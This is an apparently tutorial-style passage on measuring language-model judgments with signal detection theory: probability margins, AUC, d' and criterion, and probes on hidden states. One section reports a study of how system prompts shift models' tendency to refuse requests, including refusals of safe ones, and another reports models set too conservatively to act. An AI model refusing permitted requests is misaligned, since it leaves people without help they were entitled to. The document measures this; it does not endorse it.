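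They also objected to how their opponents had scored some replies. For example, one model had answered with a sentence about meeting "John and Karen C", and their opponents had counted the final letter as the verdict "C".

A later paper, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), explains how both sets of numbers can be right. It treats the probability of a sentence as the product of how likely anyone is to express its message and how likely the speaker is to make the errors it contains. A grammatical sentence with an improbable message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. The two sentences in a minimal pair have almost the same message, so the message's probability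 cancels out when they are compared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grammatical error lowers the log-probability by 5 on average, while differences between messages give the log-probabilities a standard deviation of 15. For single sentences, d' is then 5/15 = 0.33, which gives an AUC of 0.59 and 57% correct with the best cut-off. If, for the same model, the difference in log-probability within a pair has a standard deviation of only 6, the grammatical sentence has the higher log-probability in 80% of pairs.

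The 2025 analysis found the predicted correlation between the members of a pair on roughly 280,000 real pairs in English and Chinese. In English, the models were right on about 80% of pairs, but the AUC for unpaired sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Averaging the log-probability over a sentence's tokens helped a little.

A model may therefore be sensitive to grammar even if no cut-off on sentence probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. But the critics are right that success on pairs does not show that the model can classify a sentence on its own. Later evidence suggests that models do have the information needed to do this. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on the hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability does,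 and that probe scores correlate only moderately with log-probability.

### Larger models and unusual text

Direct measurement is no longer always more accurate than asking. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked about the sentences. Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about particular pairs, with agreement beyond chance of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. Asking a model is therefore not just a noisier way to measure its sentence probabilities.

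*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a much larger advantage for asking the model directly. The task was to choose which word to stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals and italics, and tested 17 models. Comparing sentence probabilities gave above-chance accuracy in every model, and in the small models it was more accurate than asking. But Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% when it saw both sentences and chose one, well above its score from sentence probabilities.

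Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or formatting tags unless asked, so both sentences are improbable for reasons unrelated to the stress. In a second experiment, random strings of punctuation replaced the usual markers. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for sentence probability than for the choice between two sentences, as this explanation predicts. Sentence probability is therefore a poor measure for text that a model would be unlikely to write, such as a foil with odd formatting.

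Yes/no questions gave the worst results. A constant bias towards one answer can't explain this, because it cancels out in Pasternak's scoring, which counted a pair as correct if the margin for "Yes" was larger for the good sentence than for the bad one. Either a single sentence gave the models too little information, or the question was poorly worded, which Pasternak does not rule out.

### Whether the margin is evidence or a preference

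A large margin means that the model strongly favours one answer. The cause might be strong evidence in the text, or some feature unrelated to the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested which explanation fits, using a theory from neuroscience in which an observer's choice and confidence both come from one noisy quantity. The sign of this quantity determines the choice, and the further it is from zero, the more likely the choice is right.

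If the margin behaves like this quantity, it should pass four tests, which the researchers call signatures:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it increases.
2. The average margin rises steadily with the evidence, from negative to positive.
3. Among trials with equally strong evidence, those with larger margins in either direction are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the margin grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors.

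On a graph, the fourth pattern is two diverging lines, which researchers call a folded X. It follows if the quantity equals the strength of the evidence plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a strength of 0.5, the quantity's average size is then 1.01 on correct trials and 0.64 on errors. At a strength of 2, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. Strong evidence rarely leads to an error, and when it does, the noise has usually pushed the quantity only slightly past zero. A score can predict accuracy without showing this pattern.

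The researchers showed models pairs of noisy patches that differed in contrast, pairs of circles that differed in size, and single shapes between a square and a circle. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the margin passed all four tests on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the size of the margin rose with the evidence on correct trials (a slope of +8.08) and fell on errors (−1.11). This fourth pattern also appeared in Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3, except that the size of Gemma 3's margin did not change with the evidence on contrast-task errors. The researchers dropped the size task for Gemma 4 because a response bias kept the model's accuracy near chance.

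They then asked Qwen and Gemma 3 which of two cities had more people, for 50,000 pairs. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the true ratio of the populations predicted its choices poorly, but the folded X still appeared. The model's evidence here is whatever it has learned about the cities, which may differ considerably from the facts, and the margin behaved as a readout of that evidence.

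Another experiment shows that a model can use this information well and still set its criterion far too strictly. Qwen saw its earlier answer to a contrast question and was told to withhold it unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were correct. The researchers describe this as near-optimal, because on 91.6% of trials Qwen's decision matched a rule of withholding the answers with the smallest margins. Two unrelated rules that each withheld as many answers would agree on 78%. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so a model that followed the 60% instruction would have kept most of them.

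The account no longer holds in more complicated scenes. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about pictures of coloured objects, such as whether two groups were equally numerous, while the researchers varied how blurred the pictures were. At any given level of blur, larger margins still went with correct answers. But the margin on errors stayed the same or grew as the pictures became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues do not count this against the theory, which makes no firm prediction here because blur removes evidence without favouring either answer. The margin may be a proper measure of evidence in these scenes, or it may be a rougher preference. Neutral sentences between the two halves of a bakery text work like blur, so the third test would be informative there but the fourth would not.

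Even when all four tests succeed, they do not show that the margin is a probability of being right, because raw evidence would produce the same patterns as long as its reliability stayed constant.

Response bias also complicates the use of the margin as a measure of confidence. In the ten-text example, the consistent text with a margin of 0.5 shows the strongest evidence of consistency relative to a cut-off of 3.8, even though it looks like the model's least certain "yes". The tester can therefore interpret the size of a margin only after finding the neutral point.

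The neutral point may also differ between texts. Asking the question in both directions, as Huang did, can separate the neutral point from the evidence. Suppose a text has a margin of 3 for "Does it contain a contradiction?" and −1 for "Are all the statements consistent?". If the lean towards "yes" is the same for both questions, it is half the sum, 1, and the evidence for a contradiction is half the difference, 2.

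### Reading the right tokens

An answer's probability can be split across several spellings. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.28, "yes" 0.22, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.05. The most probable token is "No", and the log-probability margin of "Yes" over "No" is −0.22. Adding up the spellings gives 0.50 for yes and 0.40 for no, which changes the margin to +0.22. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds the probabilities of a word with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. This still misses other ways of giving the same answer, such as "Certainly". The tester should therefore report how much of the total probability the counted tokens cover, because if they cover only 2%, the margin compares two replies that the model would almost never give.

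Comparing answers of different lengths causes another distortion. A four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.06, so it ranks below a one-token answer with a probability of 0.1. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens reverses the ranking. Hu and Frank averaged for this reason when they compared sums of money with different numbers of digits. But averaging can favour long answers, since the last tokens of a phrase are often easy to predict. Using single-token labels avoids having to choose between the total and the average.

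The first token may also fail to match the answer that follows. A model might give "B" a higher probability than "A" as the first token, then write a sentence that chooses A or refuses to choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were about equally robust for only one model, Mistral, whose first token usually matched its text.

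Song and colleagues dealt with this by adding "My answer is" to the prompt and reading the probabilities that followed. The added words make the next token very likely to be an answer, but they also discourage refusals that the model would otherwise have written. A tester should let the model write freely on a sample of trials and check how often its text matches the sign of the margin.

### Corrections based on empty inputs

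Some testers estimate a model's lean by running the prompt with an empty or meaningless text and subtracting its margin from all the others. This moves the cut-off and leaves the AUC unchanged. If the empty text had a margin of 2.0 in the ten-text example, the corrected answers would be right for eight of the ten texts. But an empty text isn't neutral. It contains no contradiction, so "no" is the right answer, and a model that recognises this will appear less inclined towards "yes" than it is. Setting the cut-off with held-out texts avoids this problem.

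Subtracting a separate baseline for each item, by contrast, can change the order of the texts. For the bakery set, the baseline would be the margin for the sentence about Ana alone. Pasternak used items without context as a check, not a correction. On these items, larger models still chose the intended sentence slightly more often than chance, so some pairs contained a clue to the answer. These clues could not explain the scores with context, which were far higher.

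### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, the margin depends on where in the reply the tester reads it. At the start, the next token belongs to the reasoning. By the end, the model has often already written its verdict, and the probability of repeating it is close to 1 however doubtful the evidence was. Kumaran and colleagues cut off Gemini Flash 3's reasoning at 90% of its length and then asked for the answer. Accuracy was about the same as after the complete reasoning, and the margins still varied from trial to trial. As with sampled answers, the tester should average over several lines of reasoning for each text.

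### When the provider shows no probabilities

Companies decide whether outsiders can read the probabilities of the models they host. In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models, and by April 2024 Leivada and colleagues noted that most of its models no longer returned them. Access can differ between models from the same company and can change without much warning, so it is safer to request the scores for one trial before designing a test around them. An interface may also return only the few most probable tokens. If "yes" is on that list and "no" is missing, the tester learns only a minimum for the margin between them.

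A tester who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. If the true probability of "yes" is p, the share of "yes" answers in n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many replies. For the text with a probability of 87%, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points with 20 replies and 3.4 with 100.

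The formula fails when all the replies agree. After 20 replies of "yes" it gives an error of zero, although the probability of "no" could easily be as high as 14%, which means the margin could be anything from 1.8 upwards. This is a serious limitation for biased models, whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. In the ten-text example, with sampling at a temperature of 1, a single reply per text would give an AUC of 0.58 on average. Twenty replies would raise it to 0.87, still below the 0.96 obtained from the margins, because most of the contradictory texts would tie at 20 out of 20.

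Recent models' probabilities can be even more lopsided. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, for the instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 31B, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995 on a set of mathematics problems. At that probability, 100 replies would have a 61% chance of all beginning with that token. Raising the temperature, if the provider allows it, makes the rarer answer appear more often. For one-word answers, this doesn't change how the texts rank by their probability of "yes" if the model gives almost no probability to anything except "yes" and "no".

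Repeated answers can contain information that the majority answer discards. Dentella and colleagues asked about each sentence ten times and found that, on average, 1.84 of the ten answers differed from the more common one. They counted this as instability, and people showed much less of it. But a model that samples its answers will vary in this way whenever the probability of "yes" is well away from 0 and 1. A sentence that gets nine "yes" answers and one that gets six have the same majority verdict, but the difference in counts may reflect a difference in the evidence. With ten answers, the standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points, so a difference of three answers between two particular sentences could easily be due to chance. Over many sentences, the counts can still rank grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones.

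## Whether bias can move while sensitivity stays fixed

A tester can turn any pair of hit and false-alarm rates into a sensitivity, d', and a criterion, c, but the formulas don't guarantee that the two numbers measure different things. Treating them as separate is justified only if something that should change the model's readiness to say "yes" moves c and leaves d' alone. In experiments where people try to detect a faint light, for example, psychologists change the reward for each kind of answer or how often the light appears. Neither change makes the light easier to see, so d' should stay the same.

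Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60 under one prompt, and rates of 0.40 and 0.10 under a more cautious one. d' is 1.03 under both prompts, and only c has changed. If the cautious prompt had instead produced rates of 0.40 and 0.03, d' would have risen to 1.63. The prompt would then have changed how well the answers separate the texts, and a d' measured under one prompt would not describe the model under another.

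The design of a language model does not guarantee that sensitivity will stay fixed when bias moves. An instruction placed before a text can alter the hidden states of every token in that text, whereas an instruction to a person does not alter the light that reaches the retina. Whether bias can move alone is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the experimenter changes.

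### Temperature changes the answer being judged

In the temperature study described earlier, Cacioli expected only the criterion to move and allowed the AUC a change of 0.016, a tolerance set in advance. The AUC rose by far more than that. These are the results for the trivia questions at the lowest and highest temperatures:

| Model | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | d_a at 0.1 | d_a at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
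|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | 1.43 | 1.50 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | 1.86 | 2.15 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | 1.03 | 1.57 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Sensitivity rose most clearly in the base model, where both measures increased well beyond their uncertainty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, d_a barely changed. Mistral's d_a at the lowest temperature could be anywhere from 1.51 to 4.55. The two measures can disagree because d_a assumes that the evidence follows bell curves, and Cacioli found that it departed from them, especially in the two models trained to follow instructions.

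Temperature fails as a test of invariance because it changes the answer that the model writes, and the study measured how well the probability of that answer separated right answers from wrong ones. An invented case with two questions shows how the AUC can rise while accuracy falls:

1. On the first question, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. On the second, it gives one wrong answer 0.8 and another wrong answer 0.2.
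2. At a temperature near zero, the model always writes the more probable answer. It is right half of the time, and its right and wrong answers are equally probable, so the AUC is 0.5.
3. At a temperature of 1, the model also writes the less probable answers in a fifth of its replies, and these are all wrong. Accuracy falls to 40%.
4. A third of the errors now have a lower probability than the right answers, which raises the AUC to 0.67.

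The logits are the same throughout. The higher temperature has only added errors that are easy to recognise.

Changing the temperature would not work as a way to shift the criterion in a yes/no test either. It does not affect the sign or order of the margins, and it changes the d' of the answers if the program samples them, as explained earlier.

### Unequal spreads and the sliding d'

Cacioli's data also show why an invariance test should not rely on d' from a single pair of rates. The slope of z(H) against z(F), which is 1 when the spreads are equal, was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. At temperature 1, the slopes for the trivia questions were 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.78 for the base model. In human recognition memory, the slope is usually about 0.80.

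A slope of 0.57 means the evidence for right answers is about 1.75 times as spread out as the evidence for wrong ones. Cacioli's explanation is that a model has learned some right answers well and others barely, while its wrong answers are best guesses with middling probabilities.

When the spreads are unequal, d' changes as the criterion moves along a fixed ROC curve. If the slope is s, each increase of 1 in c changes d' by 2(1 − s)/(1 + s). With a slope of 0.57, d' rises by 0.55, so a more cautious model would appear more sensitive even though its evidence had not changed. The AUC and d_a avoid this problem.

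### Why ratings and four-way choice disagreed

If sensitivity is a property of the model, two ways of measuring it should agree. Cacioli compared the d_a from answer probabilities with the d' from the four-option test:

| Model | d_a from answer probabilities | Correct with four options | d' from four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 97.5% | 3.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.97 | 94.5% | 2.85 |
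| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.45 | 80.4% | 1.91 |

The four-option test gave higher values and a different ranking. Across five subject areas, the two measures were positively correlated in every model, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Cacioli attributes this to the small number of areas and to scores near the ceiling. One more percentage point of accuracy raises d' by about 0.3 at 97.5% correct but by only about 0.05 at 80%, so small differences in accuracy near the ceiling distort the comparison.

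Another of Cacioli's results suggests a deeper reason, which is that the two methods measured sensitivity to different contrasts. Correct answers were usually no more probable than wrong answers the same model had written, and d_a was about zero. Against wrong answers picked at random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model gives its own errors high probability, so they are hard to tell from correct answers by probability alone. The wrong answers in the four-option test were not written by the model.

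### Stating how common an answer is

A fairer test keeps the text and the possible answers the same and changes something that carries no information about any particular text. Laubrock ran this kind of test on six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock swapped the order of the two options and, in separate prompts, told the models that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were written by an AI.

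Laubrock calculated sensitivity from the AUC of the margin between "AI" and "human", and so could measure it even when every answer was the same. The criterion could not move in such cases. In 56% of the conditions, all or nearly all of the texts (at least 98%) received the same answer.

| Result of raising the stated share from 20% to 80% | All 72 comparisons | The 14 without such one-sided answers |
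|---|---|---|
| Criterion changed reliably | 42 | 14 |
| Sensitivity changed reliably | 28 | 3 |
| Average size of the change in d' | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Every change in the criterion was towards "AI", as expected. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but they were not all noise, since more comparisons showed a change than the 4 or so out of 72 that 95% intervals would flag by chance. Bias can therefore move while sensitivity stays approximately fixed. A difference in d' of 0.1 or 0.2 between two prompts may come from the wording alone.

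Sensitivity can change when the shift in margin varies from text to text. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16 = 2.77 to every text's margin, which would leave the order of the texts unchanged. Before post-training, the models added too little (0.18 to 1.40 on average), but did so fairly evenly. After post-training, five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied much more between texts. Uneven shifts can change how the texts rank, but the average change in d' was about the same before and after post-training, probably because the margins had also become more spread out.

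The results also show that a model's criterion depends on the prompt. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order of the options and none of them with the other. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the stated share moved the margin by 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first, but by 5.61 when it gave the human share first. A report that a model "leans towards human" is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

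### System prompts and refusals

Developers often try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt. If the model then refuses more dangerous requests, it may have become better at recognising them or just more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects by treating an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as a "yes", so that refusing a safe request counts as a false alarm.

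The study used 72 system prompts with eight purposes, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. The prompts for each purpose had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named a priority, an explicit one stated when to apply it, and the third kind also included instructions for cases of doubt. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests.

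The average c was 0.30 with prompts that told models to refuse and 0.55 with prompts that told them to answer. It was lower with the refuse prompts in all 13 models. At a d' of 2.4, close to the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Greater clarity lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

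The table shows partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for:

| Requests compared | Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available, 13 models | Purpose of the prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| | Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| The same 850, 10 models | Purpose of the prompt | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| | Clarity | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| The same 28, 13 models | Purpose of the prompt | 0.060 | 0.215 |
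| | Clarity | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The criterion moved more than the sensitivity in every comparison, but the purpose of the prompt had a small effect on d'. It was 2.46 for prompts about answering, 2.28 for prompts about clarification and 2.25 for prompts about evidence. These differences may come from the scoring. Clarifying questions and safe alternatives counted as "no", so a model that recognised a dangerous request and replied with a question scored a miss. Prompts about clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%.

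Some prompts also told the model which requests to treat as unsafe. This could improve its judgment as well as change its caution, so the study is not a pure test of whether sensitivity stays fixed when bias moves. The labels add further uncertainty, because Llama-3.1-8B classified the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of 105 replies from the three frontier models.

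A prompt meant to change only the criterion can also lower sensitivity. In Cacioli's study, a system prompt meant to make two models more cautious changed the criterion, c, by at most 0.11 but lowered sensitivity, d_a, by 0.11 to 0.25.

### A zero that does not depend on the benchmark

Even when sensitivity and bias can be separated, values of the criterion c from two benchmarks are hard to compare, because each is measured from the midpoint between that benchmark's average negative and positive cases. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 1. If the negative cases in one benchmark average −1 and the positive cases average 1, the midpoint is 0 and c is +1, so the model appears cautious. If the averages in another benchmark are 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2 and c is −1, so the model appears lax even though its cut-off is still 1.

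Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FLIPACT in which a rule computes the evidence for each question. The questions ask whether using a tool is a wise choice in some physical situation. The rule uses three numbers:

- v is the state of the object, from −3 to +3, with 0 as normal.
- δ is the direction in which the tool pushes the state, either +1 or −1.
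- μ is the strength of the tool, from 1 to 3.

The tool changes the state from v to v + δμ. The evidence score is the distance from normal before the action minus the distance after it:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. Language models helped assign the tools' properties, but the rule computed every right answer.

The questions come in groups of four, which cross two tools with two states. One group uses a humidifier, which adds 2 units of moisture, and an industrial dehumidifier, which removes 3:

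| State of the room | Tool | State afterwards | ΔU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dry (−2) | Humidifier | 0 | 2 − 0 = +2 | Yes |
| Very dry (−2) | Dehumidifier | −5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | No |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | Humidifier | +5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | No |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | Dehumidifier | 0 | 3 − 0 = +3 | Yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do. A model that always answers in favor of humidifiers gets one humidifier question right and the other wrong, so a model has to use the state of the room to do better than chance.

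For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. A τ above zero means the model needs more evidence than the rule requires.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. Sensitivity tended to rise with size within a model family, for example from 0.34 in Qwen3-4B to 0.58 in Qwen3-32B. The researchers could locate the criterion well within the range of scores for 21 of the models tested without reasoning, and 18 of these were conservative. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

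Part of this caution was a preference for the word "no". To separate that preference from a reluctance to act, the researchers also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Huang used flip pairs in much the same way. For Qwen3.5-9B, τ was +3.37 on the original question, with 3.04 coming from the preference for "no" and 0.32 from the evidence. Three other models showed the same pattern. The remaining twelve stayed conservative after the researchers removed the effect of word preference.

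The curve fits the models' behaviour less well than its simple form suggests. These are the median shares of "yes" answers among the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models distinguished harmful actions from the rest but hardly responded to how harmful or helpful an action was. Actions with a score of zero overshoot and leave the object as far from normal as before, yet the models accepted them about as often as helpful ones. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore use only its sign and its rank among the models.

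τ also depends on sensitivity. It closely follows 3.22 × c/d' − 0.09, so a model with a c of 0.5 has a τ of 1.52 if its d' is 1, but 0.72 if its d' is 2. A model that becomes more sensitive will therefore appear less conservative even if its c stays the same.

The fixed zero makes models comparable on FLIPACT but doesn't carry over to other tests. Among 18 models, the slope a correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The correlation between τ and c was close to zero on two of the four and not significant on a third. On the fourth it was 0.51, but this depended on three models. Sensitivity appears to be a fairly general trait, but the criterion has to be measured in the setting where it matters.

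### Moving the criterion inside the model

Dong and colleagues also changed the criterion without changing the prompt. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden state as it runs. To find the vector's direction, they trained a probe to predict the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, without using labels for which answers were right. They then added multiples of that vector while the model decided whether a request needed a tool.

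In the 2501 release of Mistral Small, steering made the model call a tool on 55% of requests, up from 37%, and moved c from +0.39 to −0.13. Of 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the controls, which included random directions of the same size. The stability of d' is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed fixed, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

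A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the change became part of their weights, and tested them on FLIPACT questions kept out of the training:

| Model | a before | a after | τ before | τ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
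| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% |

None of the changes in a was significant. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the researchers could also rule out a change larger than 0.12, but for the other two models the data were too imprecise to do so. Most of the shift was towards the word "yes", since it largely reversed when the question was reversed. It is therefore a response bias in the ordinary sense, and less clearly a new willingness to act.

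The models were then tested on five other benchmarks that had not been used to choose the steering strength. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the criterion moved towards acting and the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. This is the best evidence so far that bias and sensitivity can be separated in a language model.

A tester who had only yes/no answers would have mistaken one of these results for a large gain in ability. On a benchmark that asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72, while its AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. The slope of the model's ROC line was 1.42 and c had moved by −1.99, so the formula for unequal spreads predicts a rise in d' of 0.69 from the change in criterion alone.

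Training on the right answers, by contrast, raised a by 0.48 to 1.19 in the four models and also brought τ close to zero. The criterion can therefore move while sensitivity stays fixed, but this experiment gives no example of sensitivity changing without the criterion.

### A check for any tester

A tester can run the same kind of check on the bakery set before relying on a d' and a c:

1. Choose a change that says nothing about any particular text, such as the order of "yes" and "no" or a sentence stating that about 20% or about 80% of the texts contain a contradiction. Labelled examples are unsuitable, because they can recentre the margins but can also teach the model what to look for.
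2. Run every text under both versions and record the margins. If the model gives the same answer to 98% of the texts or more under either version, the criterion has little room to move.
3. Compute the change in c and the change in AUC. Resample whole scenarios for the uncertainty intervals, using the same scenarios for both versions each time.
4. Compare the change in AUC with a tolerance chosen in advance. The split passes if the criterion clearly moved and the whole 90% interval for the change in AUC lies within the tolerance.

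There is no standard for how much sensitivity can change and still count as fixed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges damage to buildings, allows a change of 0.10 in d'. Dong and colleagues allow 0.02 in AUC. These limits are about equally strict when the AUC is near 0.77, but near 0.95 a change of 0.02 in AUC corresponds to about 0.3 in d'.

A statistically insignificant change in AUC is not enough to show that sensitivity stayed fixed, because a large change can go undetected in a small sample. With 240 texts of each kind and an AUC of 0.77, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.02, even before accounting for related texts. A tolerance of 0.02 is realistic only because both versions use the same texts, so much of the error cancels when the two AUCs are compared.

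What the tester should report depends on the result:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| The criterion moved and the AUC stayed within the tolerance | One sensitivity for the model, and a separate c for each prompt |
| The AUC stayed within the tolerance but d' from the yes/no answers changed | The AUC or d_a, without the d' from a single pair of rates |
| The interval for the AUC extends beyond the tolerance on one or both sides but includes zero | That the test is undecided, with the interval; more scenarios are needed |
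| The AUC changed by more than the tolerance | The AUC and c for each prompt, and the range across prompts; comparisons between models only on identical prompts |
| The criterion did not move because the answers were one-sided | The AUC, with the split marked as untested |
| The criterion did not move although the answers varied | That the change had no effect on bias, so the test has to be repeated with a stronger one |

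If the AUC has changed, the tester should calculate how much each text's margin shifted between the two versions. A few texts with unusually large shifts may share a feature, such as a negation or an odd format, that interacts with the prompt's wording. Removing those texts after seeing the result would make the test too easy to pass, so the tester should write new scenarios with and without that feature and run the check again.

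## Training probes on hidden states

Answers and margins both come from the end of a model's computation. A tester who has the model's weights can look for discrimination earlier, by training a probe on the hidden states. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

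P(contradiction) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and w·h + b is a text's position along it. The tester can rank texts by this score and compute an AUC, as with the margin.

### Fitting the probe and testing it

A probe can fit its training data perfectly without having found anything. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which has enough weights to fit any labels, including random ones. Only performance on new texts counts. For the 480 bakery texts, the procedure is:

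1. Choose a position. A contradiction can't show up before the word that completes it. Testers often use the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.
2. Run every text once and save the hidden state at that position for a range of layers.
3. Divide the 60 scenarios into ten folds of six, keeping the eight versions of each scenario together.
4. Set one fold aside. Split the other nine again to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample.
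5. Train a probe with those settings on the nine folds and score the 48 texts in the tenth. Repeat until every fold has been the test fold once.
6. Compute the AUC within each fold and average, because probes from different folds may use different scales. Resample whole scenarios for the uncertainty interval.

Villuri and colleagues used much the same method on the small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions. The questions covered 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics, and they held out one entire structure at a time. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 (interval 0.950 to 0.976), and at least 0.90 on every held-out structure.

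The layer has to be chosen inside the training folds because the best of many layers can look good even when none of them carries a signal. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. The AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case, so a reported AUC of 0.6 at the "best layer" may reflect no signal. When the signal is strong, choosing the layer inside the training folds hardly changes the result, and Villuri and colleagues got the same AUC to within 0.001 either way.

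### Information that a limited observer can use

The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the prompt than the prompt itself does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and conclude that probing may not be well grounded unless researchers define what makes information easy to extract. An unlimited decoder could find every contradiction in the bakery set from the raw text, without a language model.

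Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition of this kind. They give the example of an intercepted message in code. To someone with unlimited computing power it reveals the enemy's plans, and to everyone else it reveals nothing. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the observer, whom they represent by the set V of predictors that the observer is able to apply:

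I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

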